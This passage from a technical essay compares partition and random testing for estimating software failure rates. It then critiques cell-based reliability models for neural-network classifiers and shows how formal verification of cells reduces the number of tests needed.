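p = 1 − (1 − h)^(1/L)

With 20 subdomains and h = 0.001, p is 0.00005, 20 times stricter than the requirement for the whole program. Each subdomain has one kind of success, so it needs ln(1/α)/p tests, and the tester has to run that many in each of the 20. For overall random testing, Hamlet and Taylor use h itself and allow K = 2L = 40 kinds of outcome, a success and a failure for each subdomain.

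| Confidence | Random tests | Tests in all 20 subdomains | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 62,400 | 2,760,000 | 44 |
| 90% | 48,300 | 921,000 | 19 |
| 50% | 39,700 | 277,000 | 7 |
| 5% | 30,200 | 20,500 | 0.7 |
| 1% | 26,800 | 4,000 | 0.15 |

The random-testing figures are Hamlet and Taylor's, with the first row read as 99.9% confidence. The other two columns follow from their formulas. The ratios they print are about twice as high, from 89 in the first row to 0.30 in the last, perhaps because of a factor of two in their calculation. Either way, random testing needs many times fewer tests than partition testing at any confidence a tester would want. Hamlet and Taylor remark that partition testing ought to be a "divide and conquer" strategy but fails under these assumptions.

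They had doubts about the model. For random testing, the formula overstates the number of tests needed, both because p underestimates the chance of drawing something new and because there may be fewer than 40 kinds. Correcting this would widen the gap. They worried more that classifying each result by the subdomain of its input seems arbitrary, because the classification affects the answer but has nothing to do with how a random tester works. They also saw no way to draw independent samples from all possible executions, since the tester controls only the inputs, and these favour some executions and make others very hard to produce. They called the theory "more questionable" than the conventional one but called its results provocative.

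The model also uses p in two senses when it moves from the whole program to its subdomains. When it multiplies (1 − p) across the subdomains, p is the probability that a given subdomain contains a failure, but when it calculates the number of tests, p is the fraction of executions that fail. These quantities are not interchangeable, because a subdomain may be quite likely to contain a failing input and still fail on only a tiny fraction of its inputs. The large ratios depend on treating them as equal.

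In the failure-rate model, partitioning does not increase the number of tests needed. If a program fails on at most 0.1% of the inputs in each of 20 equally used subdomains, it fails on at most 0.1% of inputs overall, because the overall rate is a weighted average of the subdomain rates. Establishing that overall bound at 90% confidence takes about 2,300 passing tests either way, compared with 921,000 in the defect model. Hamlet and Taylor's second result is therefore a reason to doubt that partitioned tests can show a program to be free of defects, but it has little bearing on whether they can show that failures are rare.

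Hamlet's 1985 report is also more favourable to partitions than the table indicates. He argues that if failures are equally likely in every subdomain and random tests might neglect some subdomains, no sample of the whole domain, however large, gives as much assurance as tests within each subdomain. He considers equal likelihood a reasonable assumption when the subdomains are based on the specification and none is harder to program than the others.

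### Bayesian estimates

A confidence bound does not take into account the tester's earlier beliefs about the failure rate. *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures* (Miller, Morell and colleagues, 1992) gives Bayesian formulas that combine the results of random tests with the input distribution and a *prior*, a probability distribution that expresses those beliefs. The formulas do not require all inputs to be equally likely.

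The usual prior for a failure rate is the beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b. They work like a failures and b successes that the tester counts before testing begins. After n passing tests, the expected failure rate is

a/(a + b + n)

With a = b = 1, every failure rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible before testing, and the estimate after n passing tests is 1/(n + 2). After 100 passing tests it is 0.0098, which is more believable than zero. The failure rate then has a 95% probability of being below 0.029, almost the same as the confidence bound.

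For a partition, the tester can estimate each subdomain separately and add up the results by weight. With the same flat prior in every subdomain, this gives

Σ w_i/(n_i + 2)

In the four-subdomain example, the estimate is 0.030 for proportional sampling and 0.037 for even allocation. Both are at least three times the 0.0098 that the same 100 passes give without a partition. The program and the test results are the same, so the difference must come from the prior.

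Four separate flat priors treat each subdomain's failure rate as equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, independently of the others. The overall failure rate θ can then be low only if several subdomains have low failure rates at once. Before any testing, the probability that θ is below 0.01 is 1% under a single flat prior but only about 3 in a million under four separate ones. A finer partition makes the prior even more pessimistic. If the tester instead believes that all the subdomains share one unknown failure rate, the estimate is 0.0098 however the tests are allocated.

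The truth is probably in between, since subdomains share code and developers but differ in difficulty. A tester who uses a Bayesian estimate with a partition therefore has to assume how the subdomains' failure rates are related, and with few tests in each subdomain, this assumption can affect the estimate more than the test results do. Choosing a prior is already hard for a single failure rate. *Quantifying parameters for Bayesian prior assumptions when estimating the probability of failure* covers that problem, using the formulas of Miller and colleagues.

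Miller and colleagues also considered what to do when a program's use changes after testing. According to Bishop and Povyakalo, they suggested discarding test results that do not fit the new usage profile but did not formally justify this. Bishop and Povyakalo's count of relevant tests justifies it for confidence bounds, because surplus tests in a subdomain do not lower the bound.

### What is left after repair

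The analysis so far assumes that the program doesn't change during testing. In practice, a test suite usually passes because developers have fixed the faults it exposed. Frankl and colleagues accept that detection probability may be a good guide to when to stop testing, since a lack of failures is most reassuring when the tests were likely to find them. But they argue that it is a poor way to judge methods meant to improve a program. They propose comparing methods by the failure rate that remains after repairs, which they call delivered reliability.

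Their model divides the failing inputs into separate *failure regions*, each of which a single repair removes completely. Region i causes a failure in use with probability q_i, and one debug test hits it with probability d_i. After T tests and the resulting repairs, the expected failure rate is

Σ q_i (1 − d_i)^T

For random testing from the operational profile, d_i equals q_i. With only one region, debug testing does better whenever d is greater than q. If a debug test takes more effort than a random one, its higher chance of hitting the region must make up for the fewer tests the budget allows.

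When a program has several failure regions, the testing method that finds more failures can leave the program less reliable than the other method would. Frankl and colleagues describe a "debugger's nightmare", in which debug tests keep exposing faults that hardly affect users while missing one that does. Their example program has one large failure region, which inputs hit with probability 0.01 in use, and five small ones with probability 0.001 each. Its failure rate is therefore 0.015, above the target of 0.01. The debug tester runs one test in each of six subdomains. The test aimed at the large region has a 1% chance of hitting it, and the scenarios differ in how likely the other five tests are to hit the small regions.

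| Six tests | Chance of finding a failure | Expected failure rate after repair | Chance of reaching 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, from the operational profile | 0.09 | 0.0144 | 0.058 |
| Debug, small regions always hit | 1 | 0.0099 | 1 |
| Debug, each small region hit 70% of the time | 0.998 | 0.0114 | 0.176 |
| Debug, each small region hit 50% of the time | 0.97 | 0.0124 | 0.041 |
| Debug, four always hit and the fifth 1% of the time | 1 | 0.0109 | 0.020 |

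(For the second row, the paper prints an expected failure rate of 0.0010, but its own failure rates give 0.0099.)

In the fourth row, the debug tester is right about the small regions half the time, which is much better than most testers could expect. Debug tests almost always find something to repair, but they are less likely than random tests to reach the target, which requires repairing either the large region or all five small ones. Debug testing still leaves a lower failure rate on average, so which method is better depends on whether the developer wants the lowest average failure rate or the best chance of meeting a target.

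Random testing can also be more likely to find a failure but leave a higher expected failure rate. In another example, one important region is easy for debug tests to hit and 19 minor ones are almost impossible. After 400 tests, the probability of having found a failure is 0.69 for random testing and 0.64 for debug testing, but the expected failure rate is 0.00250 for random testing and 0.00226 for debug testing. Random testing matches debug testing's expected failure rate after about 1,318 tests. Frankl and colleagues admit that they had to adjust the numbers carefully to produce this case and that the difference is marginal. Their models also assume that every repair is perfect and that all developers would repair a failure in the same way, which they consider unrealistic for highly reliable programs.

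Even when debug testing produces a reliable program, it cannot show that the program is reliable. In the second row, the repaired program almost certainly has a failure rate of 0.010, and all six tests now pass. Even if those tests were a fresh random sample, six passes would give a 95% upper bound of 0.39 on the failure rate. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.02, the developer would need 149 new passing tests from the operational profile, and a program with a failure rate of 0.010 has only a 22% chance of passing them all.

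## How do reliability models for neural networks use cells?

Reliability models for neural networks divide the input space into cells so small that every input in a cell should have the same correct label. They estimate each cell's weight and failure rate, then take the weighted sum of the failure rates. In the published two-dimensional examples, the resulting estimates are lower than the networks' error rates on test data, in one case by a factor of almost ten. The most likely reason is that most cells contain no labelled data, and in those cells the models use the network's own answers to decide which label counts as correct.

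### From web services to classifiers

The direct predecessor of these models was for ordinary software. Pietrantuono, Popov and Russo (2020), in *Reliability Assessment of Service-based Software under Operational Profile Uncertainty*, assessed web services, which are programs that answer requests sent over a network. They used the weighted sum over subdomains but treated both the weights and the failure rates as uncertain. Each failure rate has a beta distribution. The weights share a *Dirichlet distribution*, which extends the beta distribution to a list of probabilities that add up to 1. Each user request then updates the weights and the failure rate of the subdomain it falls in.

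In one of their examples, a service with five subdomains handles 4,000 requests. All the priors are flat.

| Subdomain | Requests | Failures | Expected failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 2 | 0.0099 |
| 2 | 800 | 1 | 0.0025 |
| 3 | 1,500 | 1 | 0.0013 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.0020 |
| 5 | 400 | 0 | 0.0025 |

Weighting these rates by observed use gives an overall failure rate of 0.0025. If subdomain 1 received 40% of requests, subdomain 3 received 10%, and the others received 20%, 25% and 5%, the overall rate would be 0.0052.

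Five failures in 4,000 requests is a rate of 0.00125, half the estimate. The difference comes from the flat priors, which raise the estimate more as the partition gets finer. A model with tens of thousands of cells therefore needs a different prior or many tests in each cell.

Pietrantuono and colleagues also let the profile change over time. They run several weight estimators, each with a different length of history, and use whichever best predicted the latest requests. They assume that a change in use affects the weights but not the mix of inputs inside a subdomain. They also assume that the subdomains' failure rates are independent, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

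Zhao and colleagues applied the weighted sum to neural network classifiers in a 2021 paper, citing Hamlet and Taylor's article and the work of Pietrantuono and colleagues as inspirations. Xingyu Zhao had already worked on the reliability of whole systems. In 2020 he and other co-authors published a safety framework for critical systems that use deep neural networks, and a Bayesian method for judging self-driving cars from road tests. The Bayesian method could use prior knowledge about a car's components but did not specify where that knowledge would come from. The cell model was one way to supply it. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) extended the model to images and robots.

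### The model on a square

Both papers explain the model with a challenge from the transport company Siemens Mobility. The inputs are points in a unit square, and a classifier gives each point one of two labels. If the points stood for traffic lights, mistaking red for green would be dangerous, while the opposite mistake would only hurt performance. The challenge is to put an upper bound on the probability that the classifier mislabels the next random point.

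The assessor first chooses the cell size. Earlier research found that in common image datasets, any two images with different true labels are at least a certain distance apart. In the Siemens data, the smallest distance between two points with different labels is 0.004013, so Dong and colleagues use square cells with sides of 0.004. This gives 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells, none of which can contain two recorded points with different labels.

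The weights come from *kernel density estimation*, a method that places a bell-shaped hill over each recorded point and averages the hills into one smooth surface. A cell's weight is the height of the surface at its centre times the cell's area, 0.000016. The team used cross-validation to choose a hill width of 0.2, the width of 50 cells. To measure the uncertainty in the weights, the team refits the surface to many resampled copies of the data.

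Each cell then needs a correct label, and there are three types of cell:

- A *normal* cell contains recorded points, and their label becomes the cell's label.
- An *empty* cell contains none. The network labels random points from the cell, and the most common answer becomes the cell's label.
- A *cross-boundary* cell contains points with different labels. The model assumes that the network fails on every input there.

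The assessor now draws random points uniformly within each normal or empty cell and counts how often the network's answer differs from the cell's label. The share of wrong answers estimates θ_i, the cell's failure rate. The estimate of θ is Σ w_i θ_i, with the estimated values in place of the true ones, and its variance is

Σ [θ_i² Var(w_i) + w_i² Var(θ_i) + Var(w_i) Var(θ_i)]

If the weights are known exactly, only the middle term remains, which is the variance of a stratified sample. The upper bound at 97.5% confidence is the estimate plus 1.96 times the square root of the variance. The calculation takes about 0.04 seconds per cell, or roughly 42 minutes for the whole square.

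### Six assumptions and their classical counterparts

The model makes six assumptions, and each has a counterpart in partition testing.

| Assumption in the cell model | Counterpart in partition testing |
|---|---|
| Inputs with different true labels are some minimum distance apart, and the data reveal that distance | The tester can find classes whose inputs all require the same output |
| The recorded data follow the operational profile | The tester knows the weights or estimates them from a log of use |
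| All inputs in a cell have the same true label | The specification requires the same output throughout a subdomain |
| The network is more accurate than random guessing in every cell | A test oracle judges every output |
| Inputs are spread evenly within a cell | The tester draws inputs uniformly within a subdomain |
| Errors in the estimated weights and failure rates are independent | The tests are independent and the weights are fixed numbers |

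The third assumption is only half of what homogeneity requires, because the network may still change its answer within a cell. Sampling measures how often it does. The fifth assumption is milder than its counterpart, because usage can vary little within a cell whose sides are 0.004. Dong and colleagues expect inputs this close together to differ only by noise, but say a safety case should justify this for each application.

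The fourth assumption departs furthest from the classical theory, where the oracle is separate from the program under test. In an empty cell, the network serves as its own oracle. If it gives the same wrong answer throughout the cell, the vote returns that answer and the cell's estimated failure rate is zero. The assumption rules out such cells, but partition testing is best at exposing subdomains like these, where every input fails.

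With more than two labels, assuming that the network beats random guessing in a cell doesn't guarantee that its most common answer there is right. With ten labels, for example, a network that is right on 20% of a cell's inputs does better than random guessing, but its most common answer may well be wrong. Dong and colleagues accept that the assumption is strong if the network has regions where it performs very badly. They suggest finding those regions or paying people to label the cells.

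The model treats cross-boundary cells pessimistically, but they appear only when new data arrive, because the cell size is chosen so that the original data produce none. If the two true classes meet without a gap along a line from one side of the square to the other, the line passes through at least 250 cells, or 0.4% of all cells. If the operational profile is uniform, counting all of these cells as failures would add about 0.004 to the estimate, nearly doubling the published figure for the Siemens data.

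### Estimates below the test error

The two papers report the same results for the Siemens data and two other synthetic datasets, one sparse and one dense. The "unweighted average" is the mean failure rate of the cells, regardless of how often each cell is used.

| Dataset | Cells | Training error | Test error | Unweighted average | Estimate of θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 62,500 | 0.0005 | 0.0180 | 0.0030 | 0.0049 |
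| Sparse | 62,500 | 0.0037 | 0.0800 | 0.0080 | 0.0083 |
| Dense | 250,000 | 0.0004 | 0.0079 | 0.0047 | 0.0052 |

If the test points follow the operational profile, the test error is an unbiased estimate of θ, so the last column should match the test error apart from sampling error. But the test error is 3.7 times the value in that column for the Siemens data, 9.7 times for the sparse data and 1.5 times for the dense data.

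Dong and colleagues explain this by the networks' robustness. They argue that points in a plane are much easier to classify robustly than images, so the cells' average failure rates are lower than the test errors, and the model finds a middle point that reflects the profile. But robustness cannot make the failure rate lower than the expected test error, because under the second assumption the two are the same quantity. Robustness affects how failures are grouped, not how many there are. Where a robust network is wrong, it is wrong throughout the cell, and the cell's true failure rate is 1.

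#### Could the test sets be too small?

Neither paper gives the size of these test sets, but the printed errors imply a minimum size for each. The smallest test set that can produce an error of 0.0180 has 111 points, two of them wrong. The smallest for 0.0800 has 25 points with two wrong, and the smallest for 0.0079 has 126 points with one wrong. The binomial formula then gives the probability of at least that many errors if the model's estimate is the true failure rate, though neither paper makes this calculation.

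| Dataset | Smallest possible test set | Probability of at least that many errors |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 2 errors in 111 | 10% |
| Sparse | 2 errors in 25 | 1.8% |
| Dense | 1 error in 126 | 48% |

Chance would be a less plausible explanation for the Siemens and sparse data if the test sets were larger. The probability of nine errors in 500 points would be about 0.1% for the Siemens data, and that of eight errors in 100 points would be about two in a million for the sparse data. For the dense data, chance would remain a reasonable explanation even with 1,000 points.

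#### How much can the voting rule hide?

The vote in empty cells can make the estimate too low. For example, suppose the true classes are the left and right halves of the square and all points are equally likely. If the network's dividing line is five cells too far to the right, the network mislabels a strip five cells wide, and θ is 0.02.

Inside the strip the network always gives the same wrong answer. If the cells there are empty, that answer counts as correct under the vote, so they add nothing to the estimate. Only the 250 cells that the network's own line crosses contribute. If the line cuts them at a random position, the smaller piece is on average a quarter of the cell, and the estimate is 250 × 0.25/62,500 = 0.001. It would still be 0.001 if the line were 50 cells out of place.

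Recorded points in the strip would correct this only in their own cells. With 2,000 recorded points, at least 97% of the 62,500 cells are empty. If all cells were equally likely, it would take about 43,000 points to put half of the weight in cells with recorded labels. The recorded points also seem to be the network's training data, which it gets nearly all right. All three estimates lie between the training error and the test error, as one would expect if the labels came partly from training data and partly from the network itself.

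The voting rule also fits the fact that the gap is widest for the sparse data and narrowest for the dense data. This isn't conclusive, because a sparse dataset probably has a small test set too. But the data are synthetic, so anyone who knows the rule that generated them could label the empty cells correctly and see how far the estimates rise.

#### How much can the smoothing hide?

The weights could also be making the estimate too low. With hills 50 cells wide, the density surface cannot show a small area of heavy use. In two dimensions, a bell-shaped hill with a width of 0.2 peaks at 1/(2π × 0.2²) = 3.98, so no cell can have more than about four times its weight under an even profile. The estimate for the Siemens data therefore cannot exceed 3.98 × 0.0030 = 0.012, which is below the test error of 0.0180.

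Smoothing could explain the gap only if the cells where the network fails are used about six times as much as the average cell. That is possible for the Siemens data, where Dong and colleagues note that errors tend to occur in the middle of the square, where use is also concentrated. For the sparse data, the failing cells would need about ten times the average use, but they describe that data's usage profile as relatively flat.

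Smoothing also moves some of the weight outside the square, because hills near an edge extend beyond it. If the points were spread evenly, about 29% of the weight would be lost this way, and the published formulas don't rescale the weights to add up to 1. This could lower the estimates somewhat, but not by a factor of four or ten.

### The printed upper bounds

The papers give 97.5% upper bounds of 0.004899, 0.008319 and 0.005252 for the three datasets. These don't seem to follow from the formula, which adds 1.96 times the square root of the variance to the estimate. For the Siemens data, the estimate is 0.004891 and the value in the "variance" column is 0.000004. The printed bound equals 0.004891 + 1.96 × 0.000004, which omits the square root. Taking the square root would give bounds of about 0.0088, 0.0156 and 0.0080 for the three datasets.

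The column may have the wrong heading. The printed bounds are consistent with the formula if the column holds standard deviations, and the size of the numbers makes this more likely. In the Siemens example, the variance formula gives less than 0.000001 even with the largest weights the density estimate allows and only two samples per cell, so 0.000004 is too large to be a variance.

The test errors for the Siemens and sparse data are above the upper bounds on either reading. On the likelier reading, the bounds are also implausibly precise. A random tester would need about 300 million labelled inputs to get a standard deviation of 0.000004. The model gets it from many sampled points whose labels come from the network or a neighbouring data point. The variance measures how much the results would change if the assessor drew new samples, and doesn't account for wrong labels or a density surface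 with the wrong shape.

The independence assumption tightens the bounds further. Because each hill covers many cells, neighbouring cells get their weights from almost the same data, so those weights have similar errors. If every weight had a standard error of 3% and the errors in all the failing cells moved together, those errors alone would give the Siemens estimate a standard deviation of 0.03 × 0.0049, or about 0.00015, nearly 40 times the printed figure. Dong and colleagues concede that independence is hard to justify in practice, but point out that other reliability models with partitions assume it too. Pietrantuono and colleagues' Dirichlet distribution at least reflects that when one weight rises, the others have to fall.

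### Images

Images have too many cells to examine them all, so Dong and colleagues replace the full partition with a sample of small regions around data points. They train a *variational autoencoder*, a network that compresses each image into a few numbers and can rebuild an approximate image from them. They estimate the density in this compressed space, which has 8 dimensions for MNIST (images of handwritten digits) and 16 for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of ten kinds of object). They rebuild an image from each compressed point, and the region around it contains every image whose pixels all differ from it by at most a fixed amount. They then use a sampling method designed for rare events to estimate the tested network's failure rate in k randomly chosen regions, and average these rates, weighted by density.

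Each test set has 10,000 images, so chance cannot explain a big gap between the estimate and the test error. The table covers ordinary networks and networks that had *adversarial training*, which uses deliberately perturbed images to make a network more robust.

| Network | Test error | Estimate of θ |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 0.0235 | 0.00047 |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 0.0212 | 0.00018 |
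| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 0.0854 | 0.3152 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 0.1628 | 0.0968 |

At the estimated failure rate of 0.00047, the ordinary MNIST network would be expected to mislabel about five of the 10,000 test images, but it mislabels 235. For the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the estimate is too high, at 3.7 times the test error. Random changes to the pixels easily cause that network to make errors, and the estimate counts all such changes as if users would send them.

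The MNIST figures may be low partly because the density enters the calculation twice. If the data points follow the operational profile, a random sample already contains more common images than rare ones, so weighting each region by its density overcounts the common ones. Suppose that 90% of images are a common kind that the network always gets right, and 10% are a rare kind that it gets wrong half the time, so θ is 0.05. If the common kind is nine times as dense, a sample of 100 images contains 90 common ones with weight 9 and 10 rare ones with weight 1. The rare kind then has only 10/820 of the total weight, and the estimate of θ is 0.006.

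Dong and colleagues also report the plain average over the sampled regions, which does not have this problem. For MNIST, this average is much higher than the weighted estimate. They attribute the difference to a very uneven profile, but if the data follow the profile, the plain average is the better estimate of θ. Using rebuilt images may lower the figures further by removing details that could confuse the network.

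They also applied the method to object detectors on a simulated underwater vehicle and a real ground robot. On the ground robot, adversarial training reduced the detector's average precision, a score for how well it finds and labels objects, from 0.99 to 0.80 on test data. From this, they warn that such training can harm reliability when it reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs too much.

A separate case study supports the method more directly. It used CORONET, a decision-tree model with 11 inputs that helps doctors decide whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19. Dong and colleagues found that their estimate agreed with one from plain random sampling of 100,000 inputs. However, if both methods used the same rule to assign the correct labels, the agreement confirms the sampling but doesn't test the labels.

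### Later models

Recent work has extended the weighted sum to language models, where pixel distance has no obvious equivalent. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) cites both Pietrantuono and colleagues' model and the 2021 cell model. Tunctürk and colleagues, who study groups of language models working together, choose subdomains by features that predict difficulty, such as task type or whether evidence is available. Inputs within a subdomain should be about equally hard, but they need not share a correct answer. These subdomains don't require the assumption about distances between labels, and there are few enough of them to test each one with real labelled examples.

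Tunctürk and colleagues also treat the subdomain weights more cautiously than the cell model does. A short log can hardly support the belief about use that a single Dirichlet prior expresses, so they fix only the prior's total strength, s, and consider every way of dividing it among the subdomains. If m_k of M logged requests fall in subdomain k, the standard form of this method puts the expected weight between m_k/(M + s) and (m_k + s)/(M + s). With s = 2, the range is 0.18 to 0.27 for 4 of 20 requests and 0.200 to 0.201 for 400 of 2,000.

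*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) aims to certify the probability that an ordinary program's output has a required property under a given input distribution. Its implementation covers deterministic programs with whole-number inputs and requires the input variables to be independent. The property is a fixed yes-or-no condition on the output, so the program never has to serve as its own oracle.

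## What changes when a cell is proved rather than sampled?

A proof that a network is right everywhere in a cell means that cell's failure rate is zero, so the tester can run every test on the rest of the input domain. If the proved cells receive 90% of use, showing that the network fails on at most one input in 10,000 takes about 3,000 passing tests instead of about 30,000. Verifiers, the programs that produce such proofs, show only that the network gives the same label throughout a cell. The tester must still assume that this label is correct, and any inputs in the cell for which it is wrong add directly to the failure rate.

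### One test per class

In Hamlet and Taylor's theorem about perfect classes, one test from each class is enough to determine whether a program is correct. The classes come from intersecting two partitions of the inputs, one by the program's actual output and one by the required output.

Suppose all these tests pass. Any input x shares a class with some tested input t. The program gives the same output for x as for t, and the specification requires the same output for both. Since the output for t was right, the output for x is right too.

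Hamlet and Taylor called this partition "in principle perfect but perfectly useless for testing". Its classes depend on what the program does, so a tester cannot deliberately pick an input from the class "should be isosceles, prints equilateral" without already knowing the fault.

A tester can always find an input in a given cell of a neural network's input space, because the cell's limits are given as coordinates. If the network's label and the true label are both constant throughout the cell, the cell lies inside a single class of the intersection, and one correctly labelled input shows that the network is correct on the whole cell.

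### What a verifier computes

A verifier deals with the network's label. A tiny network with two inputs, a and b, both between 0 and 1, shows how. It has two internal units, u and v, and calculates

u = max(0, a − b)

v = max(0, b − a)

score = 0.5 − u − v

The network labels an input red if its score is zero or more, and green otherwise. Suppose we want to prove that it gives the label red to every input in the cell where a and b are both between 0 and 0.3.

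The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. In this cell a − b lies between −0.3 and 0.3, so u and v each lie between 0 and 0.3. The score is therefore at least 0.5 − 0.3 − 0.3 = −0.1, which doesn't rule out a score below zero. The lowest score in the cell is 0.2. The bound is too low because interval arithmetic doesn't use the fact that u and v are never positive at the same time.

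Splitting the cell at a = 0.15 gives a better bound. Where a is at most 0.15, u is at most 0.15, so the score is at least 0.5 − 0.15 − 0.3 = 0.05. Where a is at least 0.15, v is at most 0.15, and the score is again at least 0.05. The network therefore labels every input in the cell red, which no number of red samples could have proved.

When a bound is inconclusive, the verifier can keep splitting, look for an actual counterexample or give up. Dong and colleagues say the main limitation of methods based on logic solvers is that they do not scale well to large networks or many input dimensions.

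### The true label

The calculation above never uses the true label. Dong and colleagues give the extreme example of a classifier that answers "dog" for every input. It is perfectly robust, and a verifier could prove its output constant in every cell, but it misclassifies every picture that isn't of a dog.

The argument that the true label is constant within a cell relies on the minimum distance between differently labelled images. In the research that Dong and colleagues cite, half that distance was usually three to seven times the radius of the regions that robustness studies examine. That is encouraging, but adding data can only reduce the minimum distance. In the Siemens data, it exceeds the width of a cell by only a third of one percent.

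If the true boundary between two classes runs through a cell, a proof that the network's label is constant there also proves that the network is wrong on part of the cell. A tester who assumes the true label is constant there would record a failure rate of zero.

The tester also has to know the true label, and can't get it from the cell model's vote because the network gives the same answer everywhere in a proved cell. A cautious tester would count only proved cells that contain a labelled point, which excludes most of the Siemens square if there are few recorded points.

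### How many tests a proof saves

Let V be the total weight of the cells in which the network is proved correct, meaning that its label is constant and true. These cells contribute nothing to the weighted sum, so

θ = (1 − V) θ_rest

where θ_rest is the failure rate on inputs drawn from the operational profile but restricted to the unproved cells. If n tests drawn this way all pass, the failure-free bound applies to θ_rest, which gives

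θ ≤ (1 − V)(1 − α^(1/n))

Suppose a verifier proves the first two subdomains of the four-subdomain example, so V is 0.90. All 100 tests can then go to subdomains 3 and 4. If they pass, the 95% bound on θ is 0.1 × 0.0295 = 0.003, compared with 0.030 without the proof.

The verifier could not have proved both subdomains in either case of the example, because subdomain 2 has failures in case one and subdomain 1 has failures in case two. Suppose developers repair subdomain 2 in case one and the verifier then proves it. The overall failure rate is now 0.0059, and a hundred random tests from the whole domain have a 45% chance of finding a failure. The failure rate in the unproved part is 0.059, so a hundred random tests there have a 99.8% chance.

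These gains come from moving the tests to the unproved part. If the tester proves the two subdomains but still allocates 100 tests in proportion to use, 10 go to the unproved part and the bound falls only to 0.026.

The next table gives the number of passing tests needed to show, with 95% confidence, that θ is at most one in 10,000.

| Proved weight V | Tests needed in the unproved cells |
|---|---|
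| 0 | 29,956 |
| 0.5 | 14,978 |
| 0.9 | 2,995 |
| 0.99 | 299 |
| 0.999 | 29 |
| 0.9999 | 0 |

The number is roughly 3(1 − V) divided by the target. In the last row, the network could fail on every unproved input and still meet the target.

Proving some cells reduces the number of outputs that somebody has to judge, but not necessarily the number of inputs a tester has to collect. If 10% of use falls in unproved cells, a tester who relies on recorded inputs needs about 30,000 to get 2,995 from those cells. About nine in ten recorded inputs fall in proved cells, and a machine can discard these by checking their coordinates.

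Proofs also make an estimate of θ more precise. The estimate is now 1 − V times the share of failures among the tests, and its variance is

θ(1 − V − θ)/n

Random testing of the whole domain estimates the failure rate θ with variance θ(1 − θ)/n, where n is the number of tests. When failures are rare, proving the cells that account for 90% of use and running all n tests on the rest cuts the standard deviation to about a third.

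*Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) suggests a related shortcut for input spaces with too many cells to examine. The assessor evaluates the most heavily used cells until they cover, for example, 99% of use, and assumes that the network always fails in the rest. This corresponds to the bound above with V = 0.99 and no tests, so the result cannot be lower than 0.01. Running 299 tests in the remaining cells, all passing, would lower those cells' contribution from 0.01 to 0.0001.

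### Errors in the weight and in the labels

V, the share of use that falls in proved cells, comes from an estimate of the operational profile, so it can be wrong. The bound is proportional to 1 − V. If the proved cells receive 85% of use instead of the estimated 90%, the bound after 2,995 passing tests is 0.00015 instead of 0.0001. An error in V changes the bound by a larger factor when V is close to 1. If a tester believes V is 0.999 and it is really 0.99, the bound calculated after 29 passing tests is ten times too low.

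Label errors have a different effect. Let ε be the share of use that falls on inputs the tester counts as proved correct but the network gets wrong. The bound becomes

θ ≤ ε + (1 − V)(1 − α^(1/n))

Tests in the unproved cells cannot reveal or reduce ε. With a target of one failure in 10,000 and V = 0.9, an ε of 0.0001 uses up the whole allowance. That ε corresponds to one wrong input in every 9,000 counted as proved.

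A tester could check the labels by sampling inputs from the proved cells and having someone judge them. Showing with 95% confidence that ε is at most 0.0001 would take about 27,000 passing tests, the same number the proofs saved. Without separate evidence for the labels, the saving depends entirely on assuming they are right.

If the true label is constant in each cell, one label per proved cell is enough. Labelling every cell then takes fewer judgements than random testing when the number of cells is below 3 divided by the target failure rate. To support a claim of one failure in 10,000 without any proofs, random testing needs 30,000 judged tests, which is fewer than the 62,500 cells in the Siemens square. For a claim of one in a million, it needs about 3 million, so labelling every cell is much less work.

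### Cells proved only in part

A verifier may prove only a region inside a cell. Suppose the region fills a share r of the cell, its label is correct, and the inputs met in use are spread evenly through the cell. At worst, the network fails everywhere else in the cell, so a cautious estimate of the cell's failure rate is 1 − r.

Dong and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both print a different rule, which says that an assessor can conservatively set a cell's failure rate to r, the proportion of the cell that the robust region covers. A fully proved cell would then get a failure rate of 1, and a cell in which the verifier proved nothing would get 0. This is presumably a slip, but anyone who implemented the rule as printed would get failure rates that are too high for well-proved cells and far too low for unproved ones.

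Use may not be even within the cell. If the density of use varies by at most a factor of ρ, the unproved part can receive at most

ρ(1 − r)/(ρ(1 − r) + r)

of the cell's use. With r = 0.95 and ρ = 2, this is 0.095 instead of 0.05.

The tester can also combine partial proofs with sampling. Splitting each cell into its proved region and the remainder gives a finer partition, so the earlier bound still holds, with V = Σ w_i r_i. In the four-subdomain example, proving all of subdomain 1 and half of subdomain 2 gives V = 0.80, and 100 passing tests in the unproved regions give a bound of 0.0059.

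Partial proofs are much less useful for images. The regions Dong and colleagues use for MNIST digits allow each of the 784 pixels to change by up to 0.30. Suppose a verifier proves a region that allows changes of up to 0.29. Leaving aside the limits on pixel values, that region covers (0.29/0.30)^784 of the cell's volume, or about three parts in a trillion. Assuming inputs are spread evenly, the cautious failure rate is almost exactly 1, although the verifier has proved 97% of the radius. This is partly because the assumption is unrealistic, since real variations in an image do not change every pixel independently. But a tester who drops the assumption has to say how inputs are actually distributed within the cell.

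### Proving a probability

A single input with a different label rules out a proof that the network's output is constant across a cell. Dong and colleagues agree with earlier researchers that asking whether every input gets the same label is often the wrong question, because practical applications can tolerate some risk and users need to know what proportion of inputs fail. Probabilistic verification calculates guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the probability that the network's output has a stated property, for a stated distribution of inputs.

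The simplest way to get such bounds is to split the input space. The tiny network gives the label red when a and b differ by at most 0.5, which has probability 0.75 if a and b are spread evenly over the whole unit square. Without being given this probability, a verifier can bound it by dividing the square into equal boxes and applying interval arithmetic to each.

| Boxes per side | Proved red | Proved green | Undecided | Bounds on the probability of red |
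|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.625 | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0.625 to 0.875 |
| 8 | 0.688 | 0.188 | 0.125 | 0.688 to 0.813 |
| 16 | 0.719 | 0.219 | 0.063 | 0.719 to 0.781 |

(Some of the green boxes touch the red region at a corner point, which has probability zero.)

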